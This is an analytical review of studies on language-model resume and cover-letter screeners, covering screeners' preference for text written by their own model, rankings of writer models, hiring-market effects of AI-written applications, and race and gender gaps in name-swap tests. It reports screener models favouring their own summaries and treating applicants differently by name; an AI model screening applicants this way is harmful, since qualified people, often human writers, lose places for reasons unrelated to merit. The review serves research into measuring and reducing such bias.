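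The control can also be used for resumes, and it doesn't require a correct answer. A study could use the human summary as the reference and compare how often a screener prefers its own model's summary to the human one with how often it prefers another model's. The resume experiment didn't make this comparison. With only two writer models, one might simply write better, so the test should include several and use each as a screener too. Żatuchin estimates that a test with five models and 200 trials for each combination would detect a five-point premium 66% of the time, and one with eight models 86% of the time. Xu and colleagues already have summaries by nine models for 2,245 resumes, so they would only need to run more of the screening.

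## Shortlists simulated in 24 occupations

In the experiment above, each pair of summaries described a single person, so little besides the writing could affect the result. Employers compare different people, and a big difference in experience might outweigh style. To estimate the practical effect, Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Summaries written by the same model that did the screening filled more than half of the places in every occupation.

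The researchers describe applicants with AI-written summaries as "23% to 60% more likely" to reach the shortlist than applicants with human-written ones. This wording is ambiguous and probably understates the advantage. On the most natural reading of their chart, applicants with AI-written summaries got between 1.6 and 4 times as many places as those with human-written ones.

### Ten summaries for four places

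Each run began with five candidate profiles from one occupation. Every profile entered the pool twice, once with the job seeker's own summary and once with a summary that the screener's model wrote from the rest of the resume. The researchers shuffled the ten summaries and told the screener to pick exactly four, in order of preference. They did this 30 times per occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B as screeners. If each model completed all 30 runs in every occupation, they produced 2,160 shortlists.

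The same five people appear on both sides, so neither side is better qualified. A screener that ignored who wrote the summaries would choose two of each kind on average. Any single shortlist could easily differ from this by luck, since four summaries drawn at random split two and two only 48% of the time and include three or four AI versions 26% of the time.

Thirty runs even out most of this luck. The gap is the AI versions' share of the places minus the human versions' share. If all three screeners picked at random, their average gap for an occupation would fall within about 8 percentage points of zero 95% of the time. The smallest gap that Xu and colleagues report is 23 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in all 24 occupations, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for the gaps.

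### Why the gap is smaller than in pairs

In head-to-head pairs, the same three screeners favoured their own summaries by 96 to 98 points before any adjustment for writing quality. The simulation adds to that earlier experiment by showing that the gaps are much smaller in shortlists.

A screener that chose mainly by candidate, and used the writing only to break ties, would rank the AI version of the strongest candidate's summary first and the human version second, followed by the two versions for the second-strongest candidate. The four-place shortlist would have two summaries of each kind and no gap, even though this screener would choose its own text in every pair. A screener that put writing style first would also choose its own text in every pair, but it would give all four places to AI versions.

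These two screeners would give the same results on the pairs but produce different shortlists. The models that Xu and colleagues tested fell somewhere in between. Differences between candidates mattered a good deal, but not enough to cancel the advantage of the AI summaries. The paper reports only the balance between AI and human versions. It would help to know how often both versions of the same person made the shortlist and whether AI versions tended to come first, which the screeners' ranked answers would show.

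### Differences between occupations

The gap was largest in sales, followed by accounting, business development, finance and teaching. It was smallest in automobile jobs, followed by agriculture, consulting, construction and engineering. Xu and colleagues summarize this as a larger disadvantage for human writers in business-related fields. That fits the top four occupations well, but consulting had the third-smallest gap, and the gaps for chefs and teachers were larger than those for banking and human resources.

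The researchers did not test any explanation for the pattern. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Xu's university, suggests that standardized language and formatting in sales and accounting may make AI-written resumes appear to match the screener's criteria more closely. Formatting can't have mattered much, since the screeners saw only short summaries. Standardized language might matter, but it could also narrow the gap. If salespeople already used the stock phrases that LLMs use, their own summaries would resemble the AI versions, and the gap should be small.

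There are at least two other possible explanations. People in some occupations may write less informative summaries, so a model that can draw on the whole resume has more to add. Or people within some occupational categories may differ more from one another, so those differences outweigh differences in writing more often. The first explanation would be easy to check by comparing the length and content of the human summaries across occupations.

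Some of the ordering is probably noise. By the same random-choice calculation as before, a difference between two occupations is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least roughly 12 points. Sales and automobile jobs are 37 points apart, well above that threshold. But neighbouring occupations among the 24 are on average less than two points apart, so the exact order in the middle of the chart means little.

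The simulation also uses some resumes more than once, because thirty runs with five profiles each require 150 profiles per occupation, or 3,600 across the 24 occupations, and the collection has only 2,245. The confidence intervals may therefore understate the uncertainty about how other salespeople or mechanics would fare.

### What "23% to 60%" means

The paper's text compares likelihoods, but the chart's label is "AI%" minus "Human%", which is a difference. The paper doesn't define the two percentages. They could be shares of the four interview places, or selection rates, meaning the share of the five AI summaries and the share of the five human summaries that got a place. "23% to 60% more likely" could also be meant literally, as a ratio between 1.23 and 1.6. The table shows the average shortlist under each interpretation.

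| Meaning of the figures | At 23: AI and human places | Ratio | At 60: AI and human places | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares of places | 2.46 and 1.54 | 1.6 | 3.20 and 0.80 | 4 |
| Difference in selection rates | 2.57 and 1.43 | 1.8 | 3.50 and 0.50 | 7 |
| Literally "more likely" | 2.21 and 1.79 | 1.23 | 2.46 and 1.54 | 1.6 |

The choice of reading matters a lot because the largest advantage on the literal reading, a ratio of 1.6, is the same as the smallest advantage if the figures are differences in shares.

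The literal reading is the least likely of the three. The evidence against it is the label on the chart and the way the researchers report pairs, where they describe a gap of 98 points as "98% more likely". The pairs can't be used to choose between shares and selection rates, because the two are identical when there is one place and one summary of each kind. Shares of places seem the more natural choice, since the researchers recorded how many of the four places went to each side and described the unbiased outcome as two and two.

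If the figures are shares, there is also a sense in which "23% more likely" is correct. Let $k$ be the average number of AI versions among the four. The difference in shares is

$$\frac{k}{4}-\frac{4-k}{4}=\frac{k-2}{2},$$

which is also the proportion by which $k$ exceeds the two places expected without bias. At 23 points, the AI versions get 2.46 places, or 23% more than an unbiased screener would give them. So applicants with AI summaries are 23% more likely to be shortlisted than they would be under fair treatment. They are 60% more likely to be shortlisted than the applicants with human summaries, because those applicants have lost as many places as the others have gained. The paper makes the comparison with human-written resumes, for which the correct range would be 60% to 300% more likely.

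Without bias, an individual applicant has a 40% chance of an interview. If the results are read as shares, the chance in automobile jobs would be about 49% with an AI-written summary and 31% with a human-written one. In sales, it would be 64% and 16%.

In the introduction to an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues give the range as 15% to 68%, but in the abstract and results they give it as 23% to 60%. They use 23% to 60% throughout the later version. The wider range might come from individual screeners or from the ends of confidence intervals, but they don't explain it in either version.

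The university's Robert H. Smith School of Business repeats the ambiguous wording in its publicity, which refers to a "23% to 60% higher likelihood" of being shortlisted. TRAILS, an AI institute at the same university, introduces a new error in its news item *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, which states that the screeners select their own model's resumes "roughly 67% to 82% of the time". Those numbers are the adjusted gaps from the pairs, and the corresponding selection rates are about 84% and 91%.

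### A shorter shortlist

Shortlisting four out of ten applicants is generous. We can use the bell-curve model from the first section to estimate roughly how the same advantage would affect a more selective shortlist. When 40% of applicants get through, a 23-point gap between two groups' shares of the shortlist corresponds to a bonus of about 0.48 standard deviations, and a 60-point gap corresponds to about 1.35. The bonus in the earlier example was 0.2.

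If the employer shortlisted one applicant in ten instead, the smaller bonus would give AI summaries about 2.4 times as many places as human ones, up from 1.6. The larger bonus would give them about 15 times as many, up from 4. These estimates assume a large pool, normally distributed scores and a bonus that is the same at every score level, and the simulation doesn't directly support any of these assumptions. But the advantage probably does grow as shortlists become more selective, so the results could understate the problem for popular jobs.

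### What the simulation leaves out

Several other features of the simulation probably exaggerate the gap. The most important is that the screeners saw only summaries. As in the pairs, the AI versions could therefore include facts that the human versions left out. Xu and colleagues say they held substantive content constant, but this is true only of the underlying profiles, not of the summaries the screeners read.

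When the models only revised the human summaries, the unadjusted gap in the pairs fell from 98 to 79 points for GPT-4o, but only from 96 to 93 for Llama 3.3-70B and from 96 to 91 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers don't report shortlists with revised summaries, which would better show what happens when applicants use an LLM to polish their own words.

The screeners also had no job description. Their instructions asked for the candidates who best fit "the role" without saying what it was. With no requirements to check, a screener has little basis for choosing except how impressive each summary sounds. A detailed list of requirements should make qualifications count for more, but real applicants can give the job advertisement to an LLM and ask it to tailor the resume, which might restore some of the advantage.

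The five people in each run presumably differed in ability, but nobody established which of them deserved an interview. Because the two groups contained the same people, the simulation can show that one group got too many places. It can't show how often a weaker candidate displaced a stronger one, which is the more expensive mistake for an employer. The pool was also unrealistic because each person appeared in it twice, and a real screener would rarely see two resumes describing the same career.

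No applicant in the simulation used a model other than the screener's, so the shortlists, like the pairs, can't show whether applicants need the employer's own model or just any capable LLM.

The simulation stops at the shortlist, so it includes no recruiter who might notice that the summaries sound alike or look again at the rejected ones. Each run also starts afresh, so the simulation does not cover repeated rounds of hiring. Xu and colleagues suggest that over such rounds the style of the dominant LLMs could become entrenched among applicants, which may well happen.

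### Two possible remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they told the screener not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text, and to judge only the quality of the content. In the second, the screener voted alongside two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B, and the majority decided. The researchers chose these two models because both had shown little or no preference for their own text.

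The researchers tested both remedies on pairs, not on the simulated shortlists. The table shows the percentage-point gap between a model's own summaries and human-written ones after adjusting for writing quality.

| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama 3.3-70B but poorly for the other two screeners. With it, GPT-4o still picked its own summary about 80% of the time. The business school's announcement says that the two strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did so for all three screeners, but the instruction did so for only one.

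The measured effect of the instruction also depends on how the researchers adjust for writing quality. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported a fall from 88 to 48 points for GPT-4o, nearly twice the fall in the later version. The screeners' original choices appear to be the same in both versions, but the researchers changed the list of text features in the regression. The unadjusted choices before and after the instruction would be more useful to an employer, but neither version reports them.

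Either remedy's effect on a shortlist is also hard to predict. A screener that uses style only to break ties can show a huge gap when it compares resumes in pairs and none on a shortlist, so halving the gap in pairs won't necessarily halve the gap in interviews.

### Votes that resemble coin flips

The vote has a more basic problem, which is that random votes would produce most of the same improvement. Suppose the main screener picks its own summary with probability $p$, and replace the two small models with coins. Half the time the coins disagree, and the main screener's vote decides. A quarter of the time both coins favour its summary, and a quarter of the time both favour the human's. The probability that its own summary wins is

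$$\frac{p}{2}+\frac14.$$

The gap therefore becomes

$$2\left(\frac{p}{2}+\frac14\right)-1=\frac{2p-1}{2},$$

exactly half of the original $2p-1$. This is true whatever the size of the bias and whatever causes it.

Coin flips would therefore reduce the three gaps to 41, 40 and 36 points, whereas the actual vote reduced them to 30, 23 and 29. On this simple calculation, randomness alone could account for 70% to 84% of the improvement. The small models could explain the rest if they picked the human summary 53% to 58% of the time, but that would be a little surprising, because Llama 3.2-3B picked its own summaries over human ones 63% of the time. The regression may also respond to the extra randomness in some less direct way. The small models' separate votes would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues don't report them.

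The smaller of the two, Llama 3.2-1B, picked its own summary 48.4% of the time in the main experiment, close to what a coin flip would give. A voter without self-preference is useful only if it can also tell good applicants from bad ones.

Adding random votes weakens good judgement exactly as much as it weakens bias. Suppose that one of two candidates is stronger and the main screener identifies that person 90% of the time. If two coin flips are added as votes and the majority decides, the stronger candidate wins only 70% of the time. If the extra votes come instead from two small models that are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the figure is 79%, still well below the main screener's 90%. To avoid any loss, each of the two extra voters would have to be right at least 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues did not measure accuracy with either remedy, and their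 pairs were unsuitable for doing so because both summaries described the same person. Measuring accuracy would require pairs in which one candidate is known to be better qualified, like those that Castleman and colleagues constructed.

Using more capable models in the vote would solve the accuracy problem but could bring the bias back. The Robert H. Smith School of Business describes the vote as "model diversity", with several models offsetting the influence of any one of them. This works only if the other models don't share the preference. If three capable models each pick the AI summary 90% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent, the majority picks it 97% of the time, and the gap between AI and human summaries grows from 80 points to 94. Capable models probably do share a preference for AI text, so a panel of the best available ones might be more biased against human writers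 than any one of them alone.

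## When every applicant uses AI

The experiments so far compared AI text with human text, and that comparison will matter less as more applicants use AI. The Dutch economics journal ESB (2026) cites a 2024 report in which more than half of jobseekers said they used LLMs when applying. If everyone does, nobody gains an advantage just from using AI, but applicants may still gain or lose depending on which model they use.

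Pagan and colleagues tested this on cover letters. Screeners favoured some models' letters, but only slightly when they could also see the resume. The letters most clearly disadvantaged came from two small models that few applicants probably use. Evidence from real job markets suggests a bigger problem, which is that employers learn much less about an applicant from a well-tailored letter when anyone can produce one in seconds.

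### Eleven letters for each candidate

The researchers took real resumes and job advertisements from public datasets. They chose ten advertisements, for jobs ranging from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and selected 50 resumes for each by cosine similarity, the measure of textual closeness described in the first section. The 25 resumes closest to each advertisement represented the "stronger" candidates. The 25 "weaker" ones came from the middle of the ranking rather than the bottom, because early trials showed that LLMs easily reject irrelevant resumes.

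Eleven writer models each wrote a letter for every candidate, for a total of 5,500. The target length was 350 to 400 words, though most models averaged slightly less. Every letter ended with the name "Alexis", so differences in name could not affect the scores. Nine of the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, run on a provider's servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop.

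The nine hosted models also screened the candidates. They scored every candidate from 1 to 10, four times over, on the resume alone, the letter alone and both together, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. The table shows the average scores.

| Documents shown | Stronger candidates | Weaker candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume only | 4.20 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| Letter only | 6.05 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
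| Both | 4.83 | 2.71 | 2.12 |

The letters flattered everyone. A weaker candidate's letter alone scored about as well as a stronger candidate's resume alone.

"Stronger" is relative here. On the scale the screeners used, 4 to 6 meant relevant background without enough specific experience, and a strong match started at 7. Nobody in the pool had applied for the job, whereas real applicants choose jobs they think they have a chance of getting. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge both points, and also that no human recruiter checked the candidates. They argue that their main comparison, between different letters for the same person, doesn't depend on how good that person is. This is a fair defence of their ranking of writer models, but a weaker defence of any estimate of how many good applicants lose out.

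### A ranking that mostly fades

The researchers ranked the models by how far their letters scored above or below each screener's own average. When screeners saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first, at 0.45 points above average, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.36. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5-mini, the successor to GPT-4o-mini, was 0.12 points below average. Llama-3.1-8B came last, at 0.53 below.

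Showing the resume as well reduced the largest advantage from 0.45 points to 0.12, which is about 6% of the difference between stronger and weaker candidates. It also changed the ranking. GPT-5-mini rose to tie with Gemini 3.5 Flash for first place, GPT-4o-mini fell slightly below average, and the two laptop models stayed at the bottom.

The screeners' average agreement about which model had written the best letter for a candidate also fell, from 0.63 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Their agreement about the candidates themselves was 0.91. So an applicant who doesn't know which screener an employer uses would gain little from picking the "best" hosted model.

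Head-to-head results were similar. When screeners could see both documents, and excluding cases where a screener judged its own letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each won 56% of their comparisons with other writers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest hosted model, won 47%. DeepSeek-R1-8B won 42% and Llama-3.1-8B won 36%.

Some self-preference remained. With both documents visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average. The figure was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, these figures include any advantage the letters had with all screeners. We calculate from the paper's averages that the other eight screeners scored the first three models' letters about 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12 points above average, respectively, which leaves own-model premiums of roughly 0.14, 0.08 and 0.02 points. Claude Haiku 4.5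 may also have a small premium, because it rated its own letters as average while the other screeners rated them slightly below.

### Stronger candidates who lose their places

Even a small difference in scores can push someone near the cut-off out of the shortlist. To estimate how often this happens, Pagan and colleagues first ranked the 50 candidates for each job by a screener's scores for their resumes alone. For this test, they treated the top 25 as the stronger candidates and placed them on the shortlist. They then gave all the stronger candidates letters by one writer, $w_1$, and all the weaker ones letters by another, $w_2$, and ranked everyone again by the same screener's scores for the resume and letter together. A displacement occurs when a weaker candidate moves into the top 25 and pushes a stronger one out. Ties go to the stronger candidate.

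Some displacement occurs even when everyone uses the same writer, so the researchers subtracted that rate. If $R(w_2,w_1)$ is the share of stronger candidates displaced, the effect of the mismatch between writers is

$$\Delta R(w_2,w_1)=R(w_2,w_1)-R(w_1,w_1).$$

When all candidates used the same writer model, an average of 8.2% of the stronger candidates lost their places, or about two of 25. The worst pairing, in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote those of the weaker candidates, added 7.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 candidates. That brought the total to roughly four of the 25, about half of them because of the difference in writer models. These figures are averages over nine screeners, which differed a good deal. With GPT-4o-mini as the screener, the worst pairings added 12.8 points, or 3.2 candidates.

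The paper attributes the 8.2% to scoring noise alone, but the figure probably includes more than noise. The first ranking used only resumes and the second used resumes and letters, so a candidate could also move up because the letter drew attention to something relevant. The researchers scored every resume four times, so they could measure the noise directly by comparing those runs.

In this test, a "stronger" candidate is one whom the same screener had scored higher without a letter. That score may have been wrong, so a displacement is not necessarily a wrongful rejection.

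Pagan and colleagues call their estimates "almost certainly lower bounds", because applicants who use no AI probably face a larger gap. That may be true for those applicants, but the audit included no human-written letters. Among people who use AI, the gap in the worst pairing is closer to an upper limit. It would occur only if every stronger candidate used the least favoured writer and every weaker one used one of the most favoured. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture.

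The shortlist is also unusually long, at half the pool. With only five places, mostly the stronger candidates would be competing, and one of them could lose a place to another for having used a less favoured writer. The displacement measure would miss this because it only counts swaps between the top and bottom halves of the ranking.

### What the screeners reward

The researchers measured 20 features of each letter, including its length, readability, emotional tone and closeness to the job advertisement. They then used ridge regression, a method suited to features that overlap, to estimate how each one related to the scores. When screeners saw only the letter, closeness to the advertisement had the largest coefficient, at 0.83, followed by readability at 0.30. When screeners also saw the resume, closeness to the advertisement and closeness to the resume each had a coefficient of 0.60.

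These preferences help explain the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's letters stayed closest to the advertisement, which fits its high position when screeners read only the letters. DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters averaged only 288 words, well short of the requested length, and all nine screeners favored longer letters. But Llama-3.1-8B wrote the most readable letters and still came last, so other features must have outweighed that advantage.

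The coefficients probably overstate the effect of style, because the paper describes no adjustment for the candidate in this regression. The researchers chose the stronger candidates because their resumes were close to the advertisement, so letters based on those resumes will tend to be close to the advertisement too. Most writers also produced more readable letters for stronger candidates. Some of the apparent effect of closeness and readability must therefore come from the candidate being a better match.

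In letters for weaker candidates, all eleven writers used more of the advertisement's language and less of the resume's. A screener that rewards closeness to the advertisement may therefore reward a letter for hiding a weak resume, especially if the screener isn't given the resume.

The researchers also checked whether the text features explain the whole effect of the writer model. When the screener had both the resume and the letter, the job, the screener's strictness and its assessment of the resume explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer model's identity raised this to 91.1%, while adding the text features instead raised it to 91.0%. With the letter alone, the starting point was 66.9%, which rose to 69.5% with the writer's identity or 70.6% with the features. Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is little "writer fingerprint" beyond the features they measured.

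This is plausible, but two explanations can account for similar amounts of the variation in scores while accounting for different parts of it. A stricter test would add the writer's identity after the features and check whether it explained any more of the variation. The better-supported conclusion is that the choice of writer explains very little of the variation in scores when the screener can see a resume.

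### Free chatbots and laptop models

Pagan and colleagues see a new form of inequality in their results. They argue that applicants who can't pay for hosted models, who tend to be poorer, have only the free, locally run ones, which the screeners disfavoured.

The first step of this argument is wrong, because several of the hosted models in the audit were available in free chatbots:

- Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*, the launch announcement for the third-ranked writer of letters alone, promised the model to all users of the Gemini app "at no cost".
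- Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came first or joint first in the audit, later became the app's default model worldwide, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). It is free within usage limits, as the newsletter article *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes.
- Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.6 the default on its free plan as well as on a paid one.

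Axios' *Anthropic's newest AI model is cheaper and faster* (2026) reports that AI companies often launch a premium model first and later give free users much of its capability.

Running an 8-billion-parameter model at home, by contrast, takes a reasonably good computer and some technical skill. Someone who can't afford a subscription is more likely to use a free chatbot on a phone. The audit did not survey applicants about which tools they use, so it can't show that poorer applicants rely on the disfavoured models.

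The study also can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size, as the paper acknowledges. Both laptop models have about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tested no hosted model of that size. The screeners didn't know where a model ran, so the most likely explanation is that small models write letters that screeners score lower.

Access to AI can still be unequal in other ways. The clearest market evidence comes from Cui, Dias and Ye (2025). *Signaling in the Age of AI* studies Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short projects. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that drafts a cover letter with one click, but only for members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. The paper estimates that using the tool raised the chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. The estimate is not statistically significant at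 the 5% level, and the effect faded after two months. In the paper's simulations, workers without the tool were hired less often once others had it.

Free users of chatbots also face usage limits, and some people know much better than others how to get a good letter out of a model. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hong and colleagues (2025) suggest that employers compensate by running each submitted resume through an LLM and considering the new version alongside the original. This gives people without good tools some of the same polish. If screeners favour AI prose, it should help people who write their own applications more than it helps users of the weaker models.

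### What a letter still tells an employer

Good writing can help an applicant by making existing qualifications easier to see. It can also serve as a signal, meaning evidence of ability that works because weaker applicants find it harder to produce. Writing software is mostly harmless in the first case, but in the second it removes information that employers were using.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment meant to tell these explanations apart. It involved 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got software that flagged errors and suggested clearer wording in their profiles, which serve as resumes on the site. Those given the software were 8% more likely to be hired (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Their employers gave them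 an average rating of 8.84 out of 10, against 8.835 for the control group. If the software had tricked employers into hiring worse people, the ratings should have been lower, so the researchers favour the first explanation. The published version (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If the software added 8% more hires, the extra hires were only about 7% of the group's total. Even if employers had rated each of them a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07, within the margin of error of roughly 0.1. The experiment also did not measure whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants. The software corrected what people had written, whereas an LLM can write the whole text.

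For LLMs, the evidence points more towards applications becoming less informative about applicants. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). The study used an LLM to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long it took to write. Before LLMs, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Tailored applications took more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

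After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by modeling the market with pre-LLM data and simulating what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The 19% figure applies to a simulated market in which written signals vanish completely, though Pagan and colleagues cite it as direct evidence of what AI use has done.

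Part of the fall occurs because workers in this market compete mainly on price when letters don't distinguish them, and abler workers tend to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile. Employers who offer a fixed salary would not see that part of the effect, but they would still lose the information in the letters. In the simulation, almost all the harm fell on workers, whose total gains from the market dropped by 4%. Employers gained slightly because wages fell by 5%.

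Cui and colleagues also found that the correlation between a letter's tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the letter-writing tool appeared in the same market. Employers relied somewhat more on review scores from past work, which favours established workers over newcomers. The tool helped the weakest writers about twice as much as the best ones, so it narrowed the differences that had made letters informative. But the researchers found no change in overall rates of hiring or job completion.

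Other experiments suggest that the loss isn't uniform. In Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, giving applicants and entrepreneurs access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate at screening them, but more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries. Help with English may have made those writers' ability easier to see. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, without bringing them more interviews. The improvements were mainly in the standard passages, which had little influence on recruiters.

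Advertisements may be losing information too. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job posts. These employers posted more jobs but made no more matches, and their posts were more generic. A screener that favors resumes similar to the advertisement is even less likely to pick the right person when the advertisement is generic.

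In the cover-letter audit, adding an AI-written letter to the resume narrowed the average score difference between stronger and weaker candidates from 2.25 points to 2.12. This comparison favours the resume, since the researchers used resumes to decide who was stronger, but it suggests that an LLM screener might do about as well without the letter. Leaving the letter out would also remove any effect of the model that wrote it. On Freelancer.com, employers would lose more information about ability by ignoring letters, because reviews and other visible records explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated.

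## Identical resumes with different names

Names often suggest race and sex, so researchers swap them on otherwise identical resumes to test language models for bias, as economists did earlier to test employers. In the best-known of these experiments, text-matching models mostly favoured White names. In a larger one in 2026, most newer chat models favoured Black names and women's names, usually by less than a percentage point. Nobody has yet established why the direction differs.

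### 120 first names and nine occupations

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) gives the full results of the older experiment, the simulation that illustrated cosine similarity in the first section. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each resume and matched the resumes to more than 500 job listings in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They used 120 first names associated with Black women, Black men, White women or White men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.

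Three embedding models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B, ranked the resumes for each listing, and the researchers kept the top 10%. If names made no difference, each group would get an equal share of the places. The researchers ran a chi-square test for each model and occupation to check whether the shares differed by more than chance would explain, for a total of 27 tests per comparison.

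| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

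These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. (The figures in the first row don't match any whole number of tests out of 27, so they may pool several shortlist lengths.) In a later summary, Wilson and Caliskan write that, compared with White men's names, Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time". This means that White men's names got a significantly larger share of the places in all 27 tests, not that no Black man ever reached the shortlist. The 100% doesn't measure how much larger their share was, and with samples this big even a modest difference would be significant.

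The results also depended heavily on how common the names were. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to one, so the researchers chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Matching names to population is meant to resemble a real pool of applicants, while using equally common names better separates the effect of race from that of rarity.

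The comparison between White men and Black men used only names that weren't equally common, so its lopsided result could partly reflect how rare some names were. In the comparison between Black women and Black men, the names were about equally common, and Black men still did much worse. This is the best evidence in the study of a disadvantage specific to Black men.

The overall result for gender is harder to interpret. Women's names won more tests than men's among both White names (seven to five) and Black names (18 to four), yet men's names won the combined comparison 14 to three. Small differences within each race could add up to a significant one, but the change in direction is odd.

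Names also mattered more when the resume contained less. When it had only a name and job title, the share of tests showing a gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the entire increase came from tests that favoured women.

### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues tested models that answer questions in words. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in each pair differed only in the name. The model saw the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, but no list of requirements, and then answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. A second test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

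The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 of the others it passed only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is therefore

$$100\times\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.12$$

percentage points in favour of White names. The McNemar statistic from the first section is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}=\frac{509^2}{1{,}396}\approx 185.6,$$

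far above the threshold of 3.84. The four pairs for each posting aren't fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The next table shows the gaps for all the models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women. A dagger marks a gap whose confidence interval includes zero. The table also corrects the paper's date for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a year too early.

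| Model | Released | Passed in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03† |
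| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

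Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured White names. The results for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap found in field experiments with human recruiters. That is true in percentage points, but the model passed 91% of all profiles, so candidates with White names passed only about 1.02 times as often as those with Black names. Comparing rejections would be fairer, and the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest ratio between pass rates, passing about 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate is 79% of the women's, just under the four-fifths level that American regulators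 treat as a warning sign.

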